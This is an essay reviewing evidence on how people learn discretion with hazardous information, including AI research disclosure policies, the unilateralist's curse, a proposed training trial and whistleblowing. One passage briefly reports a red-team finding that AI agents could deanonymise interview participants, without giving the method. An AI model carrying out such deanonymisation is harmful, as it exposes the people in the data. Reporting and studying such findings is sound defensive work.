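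Haven, Tijdink and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior*, surveyed 1,298 researchers in Amsterdam. Each saw 20 practices drawn at random from a list of 60 and said how often they had observed each one. Ratings of the research climate accounted for 22% of the differences in how much misconduct people reported seeing, pressure to publish for 16%, and individual factors for 7%.

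The survey doesn't show that the workplace matters three times as much as the person, because the only individual factors it included were gender, academic rank and field. It did not measure impulsivity, honesty or any other trait. It also asked about other people's conduct, and a researcher who has seen a colleague invent data is likely to rate the department poorly because of it. Someone who is unhappy at work may give gloomy answers about both the department and colleagues' conduct. Only 17% of those invited took part.

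The 2013 study avoids one of these problems because people reported their own behaviour. But like nearly all of this research, it can't rule out that careful people choose careful departments, or that those departments prefer to hire them. Martinson and colleagues accept that the evidence is only correlational.

In the same article, Martinson and colleagues report their own survey of more than 5,200 research staff at 42 US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. Ratings varied more within facilities than between them. Some of this variation must come from individuals who see the same workplace differently, but groups within a facility also differed meaningfully. The researchers conclude that efforts aimed at particular units would probably achieve more than a single programme for everyone. If norms of discretion are equally local, a university-wide message about confidentiality may have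 little effect on a laboratory whose head gossips.

Experiments support the idea that a senior person can lead others to act unethically, though some people more easily than others. Barends and colleagues describe two randomised studies in which impulsive people were more willing to go along with a supervisor's unethical request.

None of these surveys is really about discretion. In *Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices, and research climate*, Nazarovets (2026) reviewed 229 survey and interview studies and found that they focus on severe violations and poorly capture routine and interpersonal problems. Telling a friend about a colleague's result is both routine and interpersonal, so researchers probably know less about it than about invented data.

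*Main outcomes of an RCT to pilot test reporting and feedback* describes a trial that randomised 41 Veterans Affairs facilities. Research leaders at some facilities discussed their climate survey results by telephone, while leaders at the others only received the results. Because every facility got its results, the trial compares two ways of giving feedback and can't show whether feedback is better than none.

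### Telling fewer people

The surest way to stop someone from revealing a secret is not to tell them. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, compared with about 10% if ten people know. Telling fewer people therefore reduces the risk even if training in discretion has no effect.

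However, restricting access may make the people who still have it less loyal. Hannah (2005), in *Should I Keep a Secret?*, interviewed 111 employees of two high-technology companies about how their employers protected trade secrets. Some procedures restricted who could access secrets, and others told people how to handle the secrets they had. Employees more familiar with the access restrictions felt less obliged to protect trade secrets, while those more familiar with the handling procedures felt more obliged. Both links depended on how strictly employees thought the company enforced the procedures.

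One plausible reason is that staff take a locked door as a sign that the company doesn't trust them, and instructions on handling a secret as a sign that it does. But Hannah studied a small number of people at two companies and did not assign procedures at random. Employees who already feel little loyalty may also be more aware of restrictions. And people who feel obliged to keep a secret may not actually keep it.

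Even if the resentment is real, restricting access may still be worthwhile. Suppose the restrictions in the example annoyed the ten people who still know the secret so much that each person's risk of leaking it doubled to 2%. The chance of a leak would be about 18%, less than half of what it was with 50 people. Each person's risk would have to rise almost fivefold to cancel the benefit. The larger drawback is probably that the other 40 can no longer help. One of them might have spotted an error in the virologist's experiment, or known a safer way to do it.

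Restrictions also do nothing about people who have already learned a secret and then leave. *An Examination of the Factors that Influence Whether Newcomers Protect or Share* draws on interviews with 111 employees of two high-technology companies about whether they kept their former employers' secrets from new colleagues. In the resulting theory, a newcomer first has to decide whether a piece of information is a trade secret of the old employer. This is difficult for anyone who was discreet mainly because of the people around her, since she no longer works with them and her new colleagues may be eager to hear what she knows. Clear instructions on handling information should help, because she can remember them in her new job.

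### Discussing dilemmas as a team

If people take their standards from colleagues, it may make sense to teach the whole group together. *Research integrity in practice* (Evans and van der Steen, 2026) studied an attempt to do this in a Dutch research team working on dementia and the end of life. From the programme's second year, the team met every two weeks to discuss an invented dilemma about research integrity, and after two years it met monthly. Meetings lasted between 30 minutes and an hour. Professors, postdocs, doctoral students and interns took part, and a volunteer chose the next meeting's dilemma from a set called the Dilemma Game.

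Halfway through the programme, doctoral students and postdocs wrote short essays about whether it had helped them. They liked hearing senior colleagues admit that integrity is not always easy. One student said that the game let them practise difficult conversations, and that the team could discuss conflicts between a junior researcher and a supervisor without damaging anyone's relationship because the conflicts were fictional. Several felt that regular discussion had made the subject a normal part of their work. This is promising, because at most laboratory meetings scientists rarely discuss the risks they say they feel responsible for.

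The team's formal two-day course, held online because of the pandemic, did less well. Only three of the essays mentioned it, and nobody described learning anything new from it. But half of the writers had not attended, so this is not a fair comparison of the two methods.

Only one person, a student, described a specific change in their research. After the team's discussions, the student cut the number of interviews in a project, partly to spare the participants and avoid collecting data that nobody would use. Others said their methods or decisions had improved but gave no examples.

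This is very thin evidence of changed behaviour. It consists of eight essays, with no comparison group and no record of what anyone did. The writers were also telling Jenny van der Steen, who led the programme, whether her idea had been any good. She recognised that she was convinced of its value, and brought in Natalie Evans, who had no part in the programme, to analyse the essays. That makes the analysis more trustworthy, but it could not correct for anything the writers held back.

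The essays suggest some caution, because three writers said that a junior position, an insecure job or cultural differences made it hard to raise questions. One student thought that the flat hierarchy of Dutch universities let juniors speak freely, while another pointed out that someone whose right to live in the country depends on their job may hesitate to criticise. Discussion can also spread a bad norm. If a respected professor laughs at the idea of keeping results quiet at conferences, others in the room may conclude that successful people think this way.

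The method would still suit discretion well. The virologist's team could spend half an hour on what to say to a friendly stranger at dinner, and members would learn what the others would and would not say. The virologist would have practised her answer and could say afterwards that the team had agreed on it. An invented case also lets a team discuss a secret without telling it to more people. Half-hour meetings every two weeks take each person about 13 hours a year, a real but modest demand on time for a laboratory that handles dangerous results. Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues, in *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, tested discussion in working laboratories with random assignment, and a similar trial could follow what teams do with sensitive information.

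### When strictness backfires

Employers often respond to a leak by adding rules. Robertson, Hannah and Lautsch (2015), in *The secret to protecting trade secrets*, observe that non-disclosure agreements and similar procedures are common, and that companies still lose billions of dollars' worth of trade secrets every year. This doesn't show that the rules fail, since the losses might be larger without them. According to strategy+business' *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, the researchers argue that employees tend to see such procedures as confusing, invasive or heavy-handed, which is a reasonable explanation for why rules alone may disappoint. They also argue that supervisors should present secrecy as part of the company's strategy, as they would safety or good service.

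Monitoring can also cause resentment. Kuo and colleagues describe the findings on monitoring as mixed, but they cite research in which it lowered employees' trust in their organisation and worsened their attitude to their jobs. They advise hospitals to monitor no more than the regulations require, in the least intrusive way possible, and to tell staff about it. Staff also have to know about monitoring for it to deter them.

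Some people break rules for good reasons. Advisory Board (2022) reports a study by Posey and Shoss in which employees committed about 18% of their security policy violations because they wanted to help a colleague. An employee who lends her password to a colleague with an urgent deadline follows the norm of helpfulness but breaks the norm of security. Harsher punishment might stop her, but it might also make her less helpful in general. Posey and Shoss recommend explaining the reasons for a rule and making it interfere less with people's work. For example, employees would not need to lend passwords if their colleagues could get proper access within ten minutes.

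A strict policy could do the most damage after someone makes a mistake. Suppose the virologist sends her unpublished paper to the wrong address. If she tells her employer at once, someone may be able to reach the recipient before he reads it or passes it on. If she expects to lose her job, she may say nothing. Her employer would then lose the chance to limit the harm, and might even take the lack of reports as proof that the policy was working.

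This argument is inferred from people's incentives, not from a trial. Hannah measured how obliged employees felt to protect secrets, not whether they admitted mistakes, and the hospital that sent the warning emails counted only what its software detected. An employer could test the argument by promising staff in some randomly chosen departments that they won't be punished for honest slips they report within a day, then comparing the number of reports with those from other departments. It would also need an independent count of slips, such as a log of misdirected emails, because reports could rise if staff became either more honest or more careless.

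## What this means for people who handle hazardous information in AI work

AI researchers sometimes learn things that could help someone do harm, and they often have to decide what to share without a settled rule. Almost no controlled trials have tested whether discretion can be taught in AI work, so any advice has to rely on evidence from hospitals, phishing tests, ethics courses and biology. How well that evidence applies depends on what the researcher has to judge.

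### What there is to judge

Suppose a researcher who studies how language models work accidentally discovers how to train them in half the time. Other safety researchers could use the method to run more experiments, but companies racing to build more powerful systems could use it too, and some people in the field want that race to slow down. Whether she should publish depends partly on facts, such as how soon someone else would find the method. It also depends on whether faster AI progress is harmful, and two well-informed colleagues could agree on every fact and still give her opposite advice.

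A test result that shows how to misuse a model raises fewer disputes about values, since nearly everyone wants to prevent the misuse. For example, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that AI agents could identify participants in interviews released by the AI company Anthropic. The paper gives enough detail to show that the attack worked but leaves out the tools, code and exact steps, and its author reported the problem to Anthropic. The author chose to publish because such agents are widely available and the attack takes no special skill, so attackers might already be using it and defenders needed to know. That seems sensible, though researchers who make this decision alone usually have their own reasons for wanting to publish.

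When a partner shares confidential data, someone else has already decided what is secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, often works with such data. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version lacks. METR's staff did not have to judge whether those passages were dangerous, but they did have to avoid revealing them. If an evaluator writes that she is less worried than the public evidence would justify, she reveals something about the private evidence. METR tries to mark where nonpublic evidence shaped its conclusions, so that readers at least know which conclusions they cannot check.

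### What carries over from other fields

The evidence from other workplaces applies best to confidential data. A company can limit who sees a partner's files, log who opens them, and write the same day to anyone who opens one without permission, as the hospital did with patients' records. The phishing trials also suggest not relying on a yearly course. A reminder on the form a researcher fills in before posting a paper would probably do more good.

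Findings about judgement are harder to transfer to AI work, because AI has fewer agreed categories of hazard. Biologists can start from a list of seven worrying outcomes of an experiment, such as making a microbe spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, repeats this list. A virologist may dispute how serious a case is, but she can usually tell whether it is on the list.

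The nearest equivalent in AI is much less settled. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, sorts information from tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Even for this one narrow kind of test, experts disagreed about what to publish. Many wanted evaluators to publish how they had boosted a model's abilities before testing it, because the test can't be repeated without that information. Others feared that it would help people misuse the model, and the forum left it out of the public category.

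Categories also go out of date. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that specialists used to separate two risks: chatbots could bring dual-use knowledge to novices, and specialised biological models could help experts do more. Coding agents blur this division because they could help someone modify or build a harmful biological tool.

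In October 2026, the UK AISI, the British government's institute for AI security, published a test of whether leading coding agents can re-create biological tools from limited published information. If they can, describing a tool in a paper but keeping its code private is much less protective than it once was, and teaching students to rely on this precaution would now be bad advice. Teachers should therefore explain why a precaution works, so that students can tell when it has stopped working.

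AI researchers also publish faster than biologists. A biology paper usually spends months with a journal, where a worried editor can ask for advice. An AI researcher can post a paper and its code on the day she finishes them, and strangers may have copied both before a colleague reads the paper. Any check has to come before she posts, and it has to be quick or people will skip it.

The speed is partly an advantage for teaching. People become good judges only where they get prompt feedback, and some judgements get it sooner in AI than in biology. A tester who keeps a method of misuse private can often see within months whether somebody else has published it and whether the developer has fixed the weakness. She still will not usually learn whether anyone used the method to do harm.

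### Conjecture's rules of 2022

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) was an early attempt to write rules for handling hazardous information in AI work. Conjecture, an AI safety company, applied it only to information that might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Staff labelled each project secret, private or public. They could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, a private one with certain groups, and a public one with anyone. When in doubt, they asked the project leader or the coordinator, Connor Leahy, who ran the company and knew every secret.

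The definition of a hazard was broad enough to include revealing to outsiders that Conjecture was interested in a published technique that made training faster. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and newcomers would be unlikely to think of it on their own.

Conjecture also gave staff example situations with suggested responses. If a researcher from another organisation asks what everybody is working on, staff should describe the public projects, and may add that there are others they don't discuss. If somebody over coffee mentions a brilliant idea related to a staff member's secret project, the staff member should listen but not join in, even if the two may never meet again. Anyone who lets something slip should tell the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it. Conjecture also warned staff against bragging to romantic partners, because every colleague would then have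 to trust those partners too.

The examples cover specific situations that staff were likely to face, but reading a suggested response is not the same as practicing it, and Conjecture did not report whether the examples helped.

Conjecture would fire people for deliberate leaks, but it promised leniency for mistakes and encouraged people to report them quickly. That promise depended heavily on trust in Leahy, who decided whether a leak had been deliberate unless he was the suspect.

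Conjecture relied mainly on telling fewer people, and did not expect its staff to be perfect. It calculated that 30 people who are each 95% reliable would all keep the company's secrets only 21% of the time. It also recognised that secrecy is lonely, particularly for young immigrants whose friends are mostly colleagues, and that lonely people are more likely to talk. It considered giving people some work they could discuss and adding a trusted friend to a secret project, but guaranteed neither.

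### What organisations do now

The Frontier Model Forum's scheme is the clearest statement of what AI companies think they should share. Under it, evaluators should publish their research question, general method, main findings and limitations. They should share fully worked-out accounts of how someone could cause harm only with trusted experts, other developers and governments. They should disclose a specific weakness in a model only to those who need to act on it, such as the developer, until the developer has fixed it or a set time, perhaps 12 months, has passed.

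Whether to publish a detail can depend on what the evaluation found. For example, evaluators would normally name the models they tested, but not if this would direct attention to one that is especially easy to misuse. But if a company names its models in nine reports and not in the tenth, a careful reader can guess why. To prevent this, the company would have to leave out the names in some harmless cases too, which would deprive other researchers of useful information.

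The Frontier Model Forum also runs a private channel through which companies tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities, as it explains in *FMF Information Sharing*. In May 2026 the forum warned that people often confuse this sharing with reporting an incident or responding to one. An employee who discovers a leak needs to know which of these to do first, and a course could easily teach that.

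Companies add their own rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* covers confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers. Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish, weighs each release separately, and formally reviews difficult cases.

Evaluators need rules that protect secrets without letting the developer suppress criticism. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out options for evaluators who work inside a company. Under one, the developer may cut material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but may not cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Under another, the developer can block all the findings, but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. In February 2026, METR published an outline of how it protects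 confidential information.

The UK AISI says in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that it keeps the details of its tests confidential so that nobody can manipulate them, and that it publishes only some results. It has also left its work on dual-use science out of its public research agenda.

The RAND procedure is the most detailed. Researchers fill in a short form before a project begins and a longer one by its midpoint, then repeat both at the end. The first takes less than half an hour and the second about an hour. Researchers score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 would mean publishing the results without the methods or sensitive data. Managers make the decision and can ask a panel that includes outside experts for a second opinion.

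Atanda and colleagues admit that the scores work badly for rare disasters, because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can fall into the same category. Many of the worst fears about AI involve such disasters. Atanda and colleagues tried the questions in an exercise and on real RAND projects, but do not report whether the forms led to better decisions.

Most of these rules guard against saying too much. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure that would also make excessive secrecy visible. A committee with outside members would have to write down who could misuse the information and how, and set a date for reconsidering the restriction. A public log would record that the restriction exists and who signed it, and anyone could appeal to a new committee. This is not current practice, and an entry in a public log could itself attract attention.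 But setting a review date takes little effort, and without one, information may stay restricted for years after the reason for restricting it is gone.

Organisations mostly publish rules for handling hazardous information and say little about teaching people to apply them. Atanda and colleagues mention training only to say that a log of past decisions could inform it. Companies may well train their staff in ways they keep private, and if so, they are well placed to find out whether the training works.

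### Newcomers who say too little

Vague rules can also make people too quiet. Some people working on biosecurity in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, have complained that newcomers cannot find out what they are allowed to discuss. Senior people disagree about what counts as an infohazard, and are reluctant to explain their judgements because the explanations might themselves be hazardous. The people with the most influence over funding are especially cautious and have little time for private conversations.

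According to the complaint, newcomers respond by deferring to their seniors and keeping to a short list of approved ideas, such as stockpiling protective equipment. One researcher was tired of being asked which of two standard projects they would choose. Outsiders also become suspicious. One professor sympathetic to the movement could not see how anyone expected to solve a problem without discussing what it was.

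These are anecdotes, and a funder in the field replied that much of the silence has ordinary causes, such as lack of time and worry about donors. Still, the behavior in the complaint is what one would expect when people hear about the harm of speaking but never the harm of keeping quiet. In signal detection terms, newcomers lower their threshold for withholding information and get no practice telling dangerous ideas from harmless ones.

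The critics proposed a manual listing what is hazardous, even if it errs on the side of caution, and a hotline to a trusted person whom newcomers could text to ask whether something is an infohazard or where to discuss it. They also wanted a private, moderated forum. A manual would spare newcomers some needless worry by showing which subjects are plainly safe. However, whoever wrote it would have to settle questions on which experts still disagree, and in AI it would become outdated quickly.

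The hotline seems more promising. Callers would get advice when they have a decision to make, as Conjecture's staff did from their coordinator, and they could ask about cases that no manual covers. A teacher could also learn what people find difficult by reading the questions with identifying details removed. But whoever answers would learn many secrets and would impose a single threshold on every caller. Having two people answer separately, and discuss the cases where they disagree, would reduce the second problem but make the first slightly worse.

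### When any one person can publish

Even people with good judgement can produce bad results when each is free to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The scientist who spoke was more optimistic than the others, not more selfish or careless.

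Suppose ten researchers know something they ought to keep quiet, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the chance that somebody releases it is 40%. In general, with *N* people who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The table shows how training or a second opinion could affect it.

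| Arrangement | Chance that one of the ten releases it |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 40% |
| Training halves each person's chance of error | 22% |
| A second person must agree and errs independently | 2.5% |
| As above, but the second person repeats the first's mistake 20% of the time | 10% |
| As above, but 50% of the time | 22% |

If a second person judges independently, both have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, for each of the ten. No course is likely to reduce errors by that much. But colleagues who read the same papers and want the same project to succeed will often make the same mistakes. If the second person repeats half of the first person's mistakes, the rule reduces errors no more than the training did.

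The second person should therefore preferably come from another team, and should write down an opinion before hearing the first person's. The researcher should not choose the second person. If she can ask the other nine in turn until one agrees, a release needs only two mistaken people among the ten, and the chance of that is about 9% even if their errors are independent.

Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all ten researchers always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be only 5%, and a second opinion would change nothing. The curse is worst when members of a varied group act alone, and such a group would also gain the most from consulting one another.

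Requiring a second opinion stops some good releases too. If people recognise a harmless result as harmless 80% of the time, two independent people will both do so only 64% of the time. Requiring everyone in a larger group to agree stops even more. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something. Conjecture required all members of a project to agree before they made private information public. If a project had ten members, each with a 5% chance of objecting wrongly, somebody would block a safe release 40% of the time.

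Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote does well in their model, since one unusually optimistic or pessimistic person cannot decide the outcome alone. But if a researcher has to explain a secret to nine people before they can vote, she spreads it by preparing them to vote. A vote is easy when the others already know the secret. If she can't consult anyone, she can ask herself whether most people in her position would publish, and keep quiet if she thinks they would not.

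She can also demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the true value of a release and people's errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can release it, she should do so when her estimate of its value is above zero. If two people can, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. Nobody will do this calculation before posting a paper, but a course could teach the underlying idea in ten minutes. The more people who could have published something and have not, the more likely it is that the person who wants to publish it is wrong about its value.

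### A course and its test

A course for AI researchers could begin with agreed cases and immediate feedback, like the one suggested earlier for information hazards in general. At least a third of the cases should be harmless. For every case, students would choose whether to tell everyone, a trusted group, only the developer, or nobody yet. The findings on ethics courses suggest that students should try some cases before they see their employer's policy.

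The teacher must not create new hazards by collecting dangerous examples. Weaknesses that developers have already fixed are a good source, because the details no longer help an attacker much. Some also have a known outcome, such as whether others found the same weakness soon afterwards. The teacher can invent the remaining cases. Students might spend the last hour practising aloud what to say to a friendly stranger at a conference.

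To test the course, an organisation would randomly choose half of its volunteers to take it now and the rest to take it later. Everyone would agree at the start to receive test messages during the following year, without knowing when or in what form. They would also receive information about an invented project, so that a lapse in the test would not reveal any real sensitive information.

After two months, and again after six, a stranger would ask them about the project. One message might come from someone who claims to be a researcher at another laboratory and seems to know half the answer already. Other messages would ask for harmless facts, and a few would come from people entitled to the sensitive ones, such as the security team of the company whose model had the weakness. The evaluator would count leaks and needless refusals.

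Such a trial needs a lot of people. If 10% of untrained people leak and the course cuts this to 5%, the evaluator needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is also more than enough people to detect a rise in needless refusals from 20% to 30%. But if only 2% leak without training and the course cuts this to 1%, the evaluator needs about 2,300 in each group.

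Few organisations in AI safety can find 860 volunteers. MATS, a research fellowship, takes about 120 people at a time, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 in its three-month fellowships in 2025. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, MATS is moving to three rounds a year and has added a biosecurity track. At that pace the two organisations together would take in about 430 people a year, so they could fill both groups in the trial in two years if everyone agreed to take part. Fellows would suit the trial well because they are mostly new to the work and soon move on to other employers. The later messages would therefore test whether they still applied the lesson in a new workplace.

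Sending each person several messages would reduce the number of people needed. If each received four sensitive requests, and each person's answers were only weakly correlated (0.2), about 175 people per group would be enough. However, people who recognise one message as a test will be more careful with the next. Fellows who take the course may also pass its lessons on to those who have not, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. To prevent this, the evaluator may have to assign whole teams instead of individuals. With teams of ten whose members behave only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), and one request per person, the number needed per group rises from 430 to about 630.

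An organisation that can't join such a trial can still have its staff practise on the cases and measure whether they get better at telling hazardous items from harmless ones. Preferably, it would test them on new cases and compare them with colleagues who have not practised yet. That would be weaker evidence than a test with unannounced messages, but better than a questionnaire about whether people enjoyed the training.

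### Warnings that somebody needs to hear

The most serious objection to teaching discretion is that an employer who teaches it may silence people with something important to report. Employees of an AI company may be the only people who know that a model failed a safety test, and they have a lot to lose by reporting it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let it take back stock options it had already granted. Such clauses can keep employees quiet without any training, but a course that presented silence as a virtue would make them easier to accept.

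Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, is the standard example. Most of the other people cleared to read those documents presumably did not think leaking them would do good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this case to make a general argument against conformity, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle.

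Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the others. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included outsiders. This reconciles the principle with his case, but it lets a person reach almost any answer by choosing who gets to vote.

A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose ten employees know about a real danger the public should hear about, and each has a 30% chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If each first needs the agreement of a colleague who would independently say yes 30% of the time, the chance falls to 61%. It will probably fall further if the employer chooses the colleague. Requiring a second opinion is therefore an excellent rule for dangerous technical details but a bad one for warnings.

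An employee can usually report misconduct without revealing hazardous information. For example, they can tell a regulator that a model helps people make weapons, and that managers have ignored the result, without publishing the questions that produced it. Discretion includes telling the people who ought to know, so keeping quiet about such a result is as much a failure of discretion as posting the questions online. Conjecture made part of this distinction in 2022 when it limited its policy to hazards and excluded information that was merely embarrassing.

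An employer who accepts this should name someone outside the company whom staff can take concerns to without permission, and promise not to punish them. Companies may need similar protection. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought firms have strong reasons to suppress what they know about risks unless the law protects those that report early.

The course should include cases where staying silent is wrong, and the trial should test whether people speak up in them. One of the unannounced messages could contain evidence that the invented project's manager was hiding a dangerous fault in it. If trained people were less likely than untrained people to report the fault, the course would have done harm, however few secrets they gave away.
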